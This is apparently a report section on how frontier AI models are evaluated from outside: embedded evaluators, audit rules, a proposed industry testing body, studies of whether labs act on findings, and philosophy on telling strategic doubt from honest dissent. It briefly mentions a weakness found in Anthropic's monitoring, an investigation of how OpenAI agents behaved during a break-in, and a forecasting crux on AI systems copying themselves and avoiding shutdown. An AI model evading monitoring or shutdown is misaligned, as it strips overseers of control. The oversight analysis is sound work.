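*FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, distinguishes second parties, who are testers contracted by a company, from independent third parties. By that definition, many evaluators that companies describe as third parties are second parties. Others take no fee but still need the company's permission, as METR did at Anthropic, and may be tactful so that they are invited back.

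Developers also decide when to seek outside evaluations. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Google promise them "as appropriate" and OpenAI "when available and feasible". A company can skip an evaluation it expects to go badly without breaking such a promise.

The paper recommends embedded assessments, in which evaluators work inside a company with much the same access as employees. METR tried this at Anthropic in March 2026 and found a weakness in the company's monitoring that outsiders would probably have missed. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had behaved during the Hugging Face break-in. They could ask for more records when the first set proved too narrow, but they could not question the model involved or look directly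 at the relevant infrastructure data. There was also so much material that they had to leave substantial analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators. Charnock and colleagues want such assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least quarterly. Under an arrangement close to HEI's, the developer could remove sensitive information, but the evaluator would keep editorial control and state whether the missing parts affected the conclusions.

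They also mention that an exit clause, which lets a developer withdraw before the evaluator publishes, would undo much of it. Suppose that evaluators begin ten assessments and four go badly. If the developers withdraw from those four, the public sees only six favourable reports, though every report is honest. This is biased production, and it carries the evaluator's good name. A public list that recorded each assessment on the day it began would at least show that four reports were missing.

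### Outside checks that rules require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further than a company's own promise. Companies that sign it must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models. In Illinois, SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the law, whether or not they consider outside scrutiny appropriate.

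Developers still arrange their own scrutiny. The Illinois law requires them to "retain" the auditor, so they choose who audits them. The European code calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, so a company and an evaluator can disagree about what it means, as OpenAI and its critics did about "many" hardened systems. HEI avoided that argument by listing each party's rights in a signed agreement before anyone saw the data.

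### The industry's proposed standards body

In September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a joint body that would test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed the idea in a July essay. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which American brokerage firms pay for and a government agency supervises. OpenAI was also supporting the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House that would require leading developers to host outside evaluators.

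A joint body could afford good testers, and no single company would control it. But all its members would benefit from tests that are easy to pass. If five developers supplied half the budget and a government supplied the rest, each company would provide 10%, over five times the average share at HEI. The body's staff would know that losing one company would hurt its finances.

Elon Musk suggested instead that rival companies test each other's models. Rivals have the skill to find faults and a strong incentive to look for them. But they also have a reason to exaggerate what they find, and companies that test each other year after year could start going easy on one another. The tested company would also have to protect its trade secrets.

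This table compares the main kinds of judge. The last row follows from each one's position and is not a finding about its conduct.

| | Government institute | Evaluator invited by a developer | Industry standards body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Taxpayers | Developers, donors or both | Probably member companies |
| Who picks the testers | The government | The developer | Undecided |
| What they can see | Mostly models before release | Anything from a model to internal systems | Models before release |
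| Who publishes | Sometimes the institute, sometimes the developer in summary | The evaluator, often after the developer's review | Undecided |
| Likeliest pressure | Ministers' economic or political aims | The need for another invitation | Members' shared wish for easy tests |

None of these arrangements has all of HEI's protections. Government institutes come closest on funding and the choice of testers, and embedded evaluators come closest on access.

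### Whether companies act on what evaluators find

A credible finding may still have no effect. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center in November 2026, Stephen Casper and colleagues looked for public evidence that companies had responded to outside evaluations. They collected 449 reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. From 1,120 findings, they used developers' own safety frameworks to pick out 211 that pointed to a possible safety hazard in an identifiable model or company.

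Of these, 179 met Casper and colleagues' criteria for a significant risk. They counted a company as having responded only if it had publicly described a specific and proportionate measure, such as a new safeguard, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. They found no such response in 154 cases (86%). Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

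Companies may have fixed some of the other 86% of problems quietly, perhaps because their lawyers didn't want to link a repair to a known defect, or because describing the repair would help attackers. If companies had silently dealt with half of the 154 cases, the true response rate would be about 57% instead of 14%. The definition of a response is also demanding, and Casper has argued for stronger outside oversight in other papers, including the one on embedded assessments. Still, a company can usually say that it has fixed a problem without explaining how, and if it says nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether it fixed the problem or neglected it.

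HEI also benefited from timing its reanalysis for the EPA's next periodic review of air standards, because a decision-maker already needed the answer. Most AI evaluations have no decision-maker waiting for the results. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" on their own. She wanted companies to be required to fix what the testers find.

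*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that the organisation checking a company send its full report, including confidential material, to both the company and a body that oversees the checkers. The company would have to document what it did about each problem and why, and the checkers would then test again. If the company quietly fixed a problem, the overseers would know even if the public did not.

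### Secrets, capture and the calendar

The same proposal would help with secrecy, which is a harder problem for AI than it was for HEI. Krewski's team had to protect people's medical records, but it could publish every result because the results identified nobody. With AI, a result may be useful to an attacker or a competitor, so developers redact some of it, as Anthropic did in METR's study. A second body that sees everything can at least judge whether the redactions conceal bad news. The public would still have to trust that body, so who appoints it would matter as much as who appoints the evaluators.

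Evaluators could also come to see things the developers' way. Few organisations can do this work, and their staff might later want jobs at the companies they examine. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they have supervised, and Charnock and colleagues suggest similar waiting periods to stop evaluators from taking secrets to a competitor. Extending the waiting period to jobs at the examined company would also protect the evaluator's independence.

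Bias can also run the other way, since many people choose to evaluate AI because they already fear it. HEI would have asked whether their earlier research was meant to advance a position. A strict version of that test might leave very few qualified AI evaluators, whereas HEI had 13 teams to choose from and picked one from Canada.

The most obvious objection to copying HEI is that it was slow.

| Date | Step |
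|---|---|
| April 1997 | Harvard asks HEI for a reanalysis |
| June 1997 | HEI appoints the expert panel |
| November 1997 | HEI approves the analysts |
| March 1998 | All parties sign the data agreement |
| April 1998 | HEI presents the plan for public comment |
| July 2000 | HEI publishes the report |

That is 39 months. If a review on the same schedule had begun when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it would finish in May 2029, but OpenAI had a model it rated Critical within seven months of that release.

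HEI spent nearly a year choosing people and agreeing terms. An AI institution could do most of that before any dispute arose, by keeping a panel of experts, a standard contract and a secure workplace ready. HEI had a head start, since it had worked out its principles in an earlier reanalysis of air pollution studies. The analysis would also take less time in many cases. Evaluators can rerun an automated test in days, though a new trial of novices in a laboratory would still take months. The six days at OpenAI were evidently too few.

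Some questions will also matter for future models, such as whether a virology quiz predicts success in a laboratory or whether a benchmark index measures the pace of research. A slow, thorough review could settle these questions, while a standing team could rule quickly on particular models.

The EPA set its limits in 1997 without waiting for the reanalysis, which had not yet properly begun. A rule-out standard would likewise keep AI safeguards in place during a review. Campaigners who wanted to keep the safeguards would then gain from a long review, so the judges would also need a deadline.

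## Telling strategic doubt from honest disagreement

Even a well-chosen outside judge has to decide which objections deserve more study and which mainly use up time. Philosophers of science have argued for more than a decade about whether anyone can tell the two apart. Most of their examples come from climate change, tobacco and medicine, where critics objected to something most experts already believed.

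### When dissent harms knowledge

The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes much regulation, once offered $10,000 to scientists whose results contradicted a report by the UN's climate panel, the IPCC. The offer seems wrong, but Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, found it surprisingly hard to say why. Scientists often set out to get a particular result, and wanting money or fame can even help a field by leading people to try different approaches. Research done *only* for money or politics would probably do harm, but some climate sceptics are sincere, and it is extremely hard to prove that a scientist has no other motive.

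Biddle and Leuschner therefore left motive out. On their account, dissent from a hypothesis harms knowledge if all of these conditions hold:

1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences outside science.
2. The dissenting research breaks an established standard of its field.
3. The research guards against mistakes that would hurt producers, at the price of more mistakes that would hurt the public.
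4. The two kinds of mistake fall largely on different people.

Studies of bisphenol A, an industrial chemical that resembles the hormone oestrogen, illustrate the conditions. Ninety percent of the government-funded studies of low doses linked it to harm, while none of the industry-funded ones did. Some of the industry studies used a strain of rat that hardly responds to oestrogen. Experts convened by the US National Toxicology Program had advised choosing animals that do respond, so using this strain broke a standard of the field. Missing a real harm would also protect the chemical's makers and hurt the people exposed to it.

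Biddle and Leuschner argue that bad research harms knowledge when someone powerful has a use for it, because scientists then can't ignore it. A badly argued attack on Einstein's theory of relativity wastes almost no one's time. But after two critics published flawed analyses of the "hockey stick" graph of past temperatures, Congressman Joe Barton demanded computer code, lists of funding sources and an account of the research history from Michael Mann, the graph's lead author, who had to get legal advice. Barton held hearings even though a review by the National Academy of Sciences supported the graph.

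Such attacks may also make other scientists timid. Biddle and Leuschner cite studies that found the IPCC's reports consistently underestimated emissions and sea level rise, and they cite scientists who admitted softening claims for fear of attack. Biddle and Leuschner concede that this explanation needs more investigation, because scientists' ordinary habit of avoiding false alarms could produce the same pattern.

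*On epistemically detrimental dissent*, an article that builds on Biddle and Leuschner's account, argues that severe consequences and outside agendas only contribute to harmful dissent, and that the harm itself comes from skewed science that somebody spreads effectively. This account suits AI better because it also covers people who exaggerate danger. Biddle and Leuschner's conditions apply only to research that favours producers, so a company that overstated its model's danger would never meet them.

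### The case against drawing the line

In their 2018 book *The Fight Against Doubt*, the philosophers Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann argue that nobody has found a criterion that reliably distinguishes harmful dissent from legitimate dissent. They consider several and reject them all.

Financial interests alone are a poor test for strategic doubt. As Furman explains in a review, *The Fight against Doubt*, a rule against them would also exclude Paul Offit, a leading defender of vaccine safety who had investments in the vaccine industry, and Rajendra Pachauri, who chaired the IPCC and had investments in alternative energy.

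Miller's *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?* gives two objections to Biddle and Leuschner's conditions for identifying inappropriate dissent. The first is that the conditions miss people who deny that HIV causes AIDS or that childhood vaccines are safe, because these people are working against the interests of drug companies. The second is that scientists also disagree about whether someone has broken a standard. One group may discard as noise what another considers a signal, and each side of the dispute over the "hockey stick" climate graph accused the other of roughly this kind of mistake.

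De Melo-Martín and Intemann think the more important question is why people believe fringe scientists. South Africa's president Thabo Mbeki suspected mainstream AIDS researchers of racism and turned to dissenters instead. According to Furman, this led to 330,000 avoidable deaths. If Mbeki had trusted the mainstream, the dissenters would hardly have mattered. In an earlier paper, *Who's Afraid of Dissent?*, de Melo-Martín and Intemann called targeting dissent "both misguided and dangerous".

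A criterion may not have to be this reliable. Biddle and Leuschner offered sufficient conditions, so harmful cases that don't meet them show only that the conditions are incomplete. Zamora Bonilla (2020), in a review also called *The Fight Against Doubt*, adds that people in politics and science manage with loose resemblances between cases and seldom have strict definitions. Such resemblances seem adequate for deciding how much time to give a critic, but deciding whom to fine or exclude would require a stricter standard.

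Silencing useful critics is a real danger. Miller's examples of valuable dissent include Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, who correctly argued that bacteria cause peptic ulcers when most doctors blamed acid. *The 2005 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine* recounts how they overturned the accepted model. A rule against contradicting the medical consensus would have silenced them, but Biddle and Leuschner's conditions would not have, because the makers of acid-reducing drugs had nothing to gain from the new theory.

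An example from de Melo-Martín and Intemann's book is harder to judge by any set of criteria. Biologists long described the egg as passively waiting for the sperm and neglected its chemical activity, probably because sexist stereotypes made that description seem natural. This could happen without anyone breaking a rule or hiding a payment, and only a critic with different assumptions was likely to notice it.

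The argument about trust is weaker as advice. Cigarette companies used the public's trust in science when they promised to fund research, and more trusting readers would have been easier to fool. Furman also doubts that openness about scientists' value judgements would help the public much. Readers need to know a good deal of economics, for instance, to see the judgements in a measure of consumer prices. They likewise need to know a good deal about cybersecurity to see the judgements in a table of cyber benchmarks.

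Miller tried to repair the inductive-risk approach by treating dissent as inappropriate if it came about through a politically illegitimate process, distributes the risks of error unfairly, or uses a standard of evidence outside a workable range. A significance level of 5% or 7% could be workable, but not 45%. Researchers also may not choose a standard that rules out a result in advance. Miller's example is a 2001 experiment in which nearly all the ladybirds that ate a genetically modified corn had died after eight days. The researcher, who worked for industry, then ran another experiment, stopped recording after seven days and declared the corn safe.

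When the two sides also disagree about what the risks are, Miller would rely on the expert consensus, provided that it rests on varied evidence and that very different kinds of people share it. This works for HIV, but there is no such consensus when a model is three weeks old and most of the evidence belongs to the company that made it. There are also few settled standards for researchers to break, so both accounts work best in older fields.

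### Six questions about conduct

A more modest approach is to examine how people behave in a dispute. This doesn't require proving their motives, and it applies equally to people who assert a danger and people who doubt it.

- Does the critic name a result that would change their mind? The philosopher Helen Longino's norms of criticism, summarised in *Critical Contextual Empiricism for Busy People*, require dissenters to update their objections after a compelling reply. The difficulty is deciding which replies are compelling. A critic who names the result beforehand has largely settled that, as long as a feasible study could produce it.
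- Does the standard stay fixed as results arrive? People may improve a bad standard, but they should explain the change and apply the new one to old results too.
- Is all the evidence shown? Reading one side's citations is a poor check. Tran and colleagues cite a study of American congressional committees and think tanks in which only 5% of the scientific papers cited drew citations from both parties' sides.
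- Do private and public statements match? They need not be identical, but they should express about the same amount of doubt.
- Are interests disclosed? An interest doesn't make a claim false. It tells readers where to check more carefully.
- Do reassuring and alarming findings face the same standard? Honest people often fail here. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* cites an analysis in which 96% of the statistical errors in scientific papers favoured the scientists' own hypotheses. Presumably they had looked harder for mistakes when they disliked the answer.

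The table applies these questions to the parties in each dispute. "Partly" means a party's conduct was mixed, and a dash means the evidence is missing or too limited to judge.

| Party | Names a result | Keeps its standard | Shows all evidence | Private matches public | Discloses interests | Same standard both ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco: cigarette companies, doubting harm | No | No | No | No | Partly | No |
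| Tobacco: Surgeon General's committee, asserting it | Partly | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| Oil: Exxon, doubting the science | – | – | Partly | No | – | – |
| Oil: Supran and colleagues, criticising Exxon | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| SB 1047: people who asked for more evidence | Partly | – | – | – | Partly | – |
| SB 1047: Casper and colleagues, answering them | – | – | Partly | – | – | – |
| Biology: Hong and colleagues, finding no clear benefit to novices | Yes | Partly | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
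| Biology: Anthropic, unable to rule out danger from Claude Opus 4 | Partly | No | Partly | – | Yes | – |
| Mythos: AISLE, doubting it was exceptional | – | – | Partly | – | Yes | – |
| Mythos: Anthropic, asserting it was | No | – | Partly | Yes | Yes | – |
| OpenAI's thresholds: OpenAI, on autonomy and the July prototype | No | No | Partly | – | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's thresholds: critics who saw a crossing | Partly | – | – | – | – | – |
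| AI research: Anthropic in August, below the threshold | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | – |
| AI research: Anthropic in November, threshold met | No | – | Partly | – | Yes | – |

A "No" calls for an explanation, and sometimes there is a good one. Anthropic gets a "No" for Claude Opus 4 because it added safeguards even though the trial result fell below the limit it had called acceptable. That was prudent, and Anthropic's wider policy required caution, but a company would get the same mark if its result exceeded the limit and it added no safeguards.

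OpenAI's row has three "No" entries, more than any other row for an AI company. OpenAI applied different standards of proof to cyber ability and autonomy, never explained what would have made the July prototype Critical, and later described that threshold more loosely for Astra. OpenAI would look better if judged on the Astra announcement alone, because it reported a possible crossing before it had proof.

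The people who asked for more evidence during the SB 1047 debate get a "Partly" for naming a result because *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a general statement on AI policy, listed four milestones, including a taxonomy of risks and research on the risk AI adds to existing technology. Casper and colleagues called these "unworkably vague" because existing work had arguably met them already. When a milestone is vague, its author can keep asking for more evidence even as opponents say it has been met. Casper and colleagues also get only a "Partly" for showing evidence, because they quoted Newsom's veto message selectively.

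Comparing private and public statements did the most to expose the tobacco and oil companies, but it has produced almost no evidence against AI companies. That could mean the AI companies are more honest or that nobody has seen their papers. Anyone judging the cigarette companies in 1960, 34 years before Brown & Williamson's internal papers reached Stanton Glantz, had the same problem. But they could have noticed from the conduct of Clarence Cook Little, the head of the companies' research committee, that no feasible study would satisfy him.

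Adding up the answers into a score would be a mistake because the questions overlap and companies that publish more give critics more to find. AISLE's row contains no "No" answers partly because outsiders know less about AISLE than about OpenAI.

### How people could game the questions

Someone who wants to look open-minded can say they would change their mind if shown a result that will never arrive. Anthropic's fivefold limit had this effect, apparently by accident. People who assert danger can do the same by demanding proof that a model could *never* help an attacker. They could fairly ask instead for a trial large enough to rule out an increase of a stated size.

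A fixed standard can be set at the wrong level. A company could also publish thousands of pages, making the few important ones hard for outsiders to find, or stop writing down its doubts so that no private statement contradicts a public one. Giving outsiders access to staff, as Anthropic did with METR, provides some protection against this.

A developer that demands overwhelming evidence before accepting either that its model is dangerous or that it is safe may seem even-handed, but under a rule-in standard the model goes without safeguards while the question is open. Anyone judging whether the developer's doubt is strategic therefore needs to ask what happens in the meantime.

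### When the accusation silences critics

Calling someone a "merchant of doubt" is an easy way to avoid answering them. The tobacco researcher Michael Siegel, who had testified for smoking bans in more than 50 cities, criticised anti-smoking groups for inaccurate claims about how quickly secondhand smoke harms the heart. By his own account in *Is the tobacco control movement misrepresenting the acute cardiovascular health effects*, he was accused of taking tobacco money, called a traitor and expelled from a tobacco policy discussion list. Others could check the specific claims he criticised, and his motives had no bearing on whether those claims were true.

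In *Silencing science*, Ungar and Bray (2005) examined the responses to a British Medical Journal study which claimed that secondhand smoke was less dangerous than people believed. They concluded that the consensus had become so strong that nobody could intelligibly question it. The hostile responses do not show that the study was right, and readers had reason to be suspicious because the tobacco industry had knowingly attacked sound research on the same subject. Still, suspicious readers should have examined the study's methods.

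Accusing critics of strategic doubt can also make the accusation look true by silencing honest critics. Suppose a claim has ten honest critics and ten paid ones. If the honest critics care more about their reputations and eight of them fall silent, the paid share rises from 50% to 83%. An observer who sees that most of the remaining critics are paid might wrongly conclude that there was never much honest disagreement.

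In AI disputes, the word "hype" can discredit a researcher who warns about a model as easily as "merchant of doubt" can discredit one who is unimpressed by it. It is fairer to name the conduct, for example "you have not told us what would change your mind", because an honest person can quickly fix that.

### Opponents who agree on a test

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together. They first agree on what the dispute is and choose a test that both sides accept as fair. Each side writes down what it expects and which results would count against it. They run the study, or let a neutral party run it, and publish the result whichever side it favours. This answers several of the six questions in advance, because both sides have said what would count against them and neither can easily change the standard later.

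*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a project in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) by 2100. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly forecasters with strong records, put it at 0.12%.

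The participants discussed the arguments and looked for "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Neither group moved much towards the other during the project. Learning the answer to one of the top questions would, on average, narrow the gap of roughly 20 percentage points by only about one point.

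The sceptics and the concerned group agreed more about the distant future. When asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, including very low well-being and large falls in population, the sceptics gave a median probability of 30% and the concerned group 40%. Much of their dispute about 2100 therefore seems to have been about how soon things would happen.

This is useful evidence that a disagreement can survive long discussion without anybody prolonging it for gain, but 22 people are too few to show how common that is. The groups also differed in background, so the gap may partly reflect how experts and general forecasters approach an unfamiliar risk.

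Threshold disputes should suit the method better, because they concern one model and an ability that somebody can test within months. For example, AISLE and Anthropic could agree on a search budget and each predict how many real flaws Mythos and a cheap model would find with it. The predictions matter as much as the experiment, because if AISLE expected a tie and Mythos found four times as many flaws, AISLE could not call the budget unfair without explaining why it had agreed to it.

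Companies can also undermine a proposed test by bargaining for a version too small to embarrass them, or by negotiating the design for months while the model stays on sale. They may have good reasons to decline a test, such as its cost or the danger of revealing how to carry out an attack, so one refusal proves little. There is much stronger evidence of strategic doubt when a company rejects every proposed test, offers none of its own and still calls for more research.
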